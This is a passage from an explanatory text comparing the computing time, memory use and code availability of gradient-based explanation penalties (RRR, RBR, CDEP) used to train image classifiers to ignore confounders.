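Shao and colleagues report that training on DecoyMNIST took 9 minutes with RBR and 7 with RRR, and conclude that the influence term adds little to the total time. They ran it on CPUs, with a network of only about 8,000 parameters.

The difference was larger in the networks that Zhang and colleagues tested. The table gives training steps per second and memory use, for batches of 16 images on a graphics card with 10 GB of memory:

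| Training | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.1 / 4.4 GB | 38.5 / 2.5 GB | 11.6 / 4.4 GB |
| RRR | 2.6 / 9.7 GB | 12.5 / 3.2 GB | 3.0 / 9.2 GB |
| RBR | 1.7 / 8.6 GB | 7.3 / 4.0 GB | out of memory |
| Activation penalty | 11.8 / 4.4 GB | 36.7 / 2.5 GB | 12.0 / 4.5 GB |

Each RBR step took 50% to 70% longer than an RRR step, and five to seven times as long as an ordinary training step. RBR used less memory than RRR on VGG-16, but on DenseNet-121 it fit in memory only with a batch size of 8, half the original.

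Searching for λ multiplies these computing times. Tuning EfficientNet-B0, a network with 237 layers, on the knee X-rays took 4 GPU hours for the activation penalty, 50 for RRR and 140 for RBR. Zhang and colleagues did not have time to run RRR and RBR on the other combinations of network and dataset they had planned. A developer with a fixed amount of computing time would have to choose between trying fewer values of λ and training fewer networks.

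Training on altered inputs does not necessarily take less time than training with a gradient penalty. On the skin lesions, Heo and colleagues found that RRR took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training, interval bounds 2.2 times and worst-case search 4.9 times. Adding RRR to interval bounds and worst-case search raised these figures to 3.5 and 7.0. They report that interval bounds give a tenfold saving in time over worst-case search, but these figures imply a little over twofold.

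### Available code

The RBR paper doesn't link to any code, and Heo and colleagues left RBR out of their comparison partly because it had no public version. CDEP has public code in both the original *deep explanation penalization* and *Re-CDEP*.

Other groups have since got RBR working. Friedrich and colleagues trained it on several datasets, and Zhang and colleagues implemented their experiments, including those with RBR, in the machine-learning library PyTorch. Zhang's group published source code with their paper, but the paper does not list which of the compared losses the code covers, so a developer would need to check that it includes RBR.

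Implementing the loss from scratch is feasible in any library that can compute second derivatives. Reproducing the published behaviour is harder, because the paper's formula is inconsistent with its description of the masks for entries of −1, and later users had to cap the penalty or search for a new λ.
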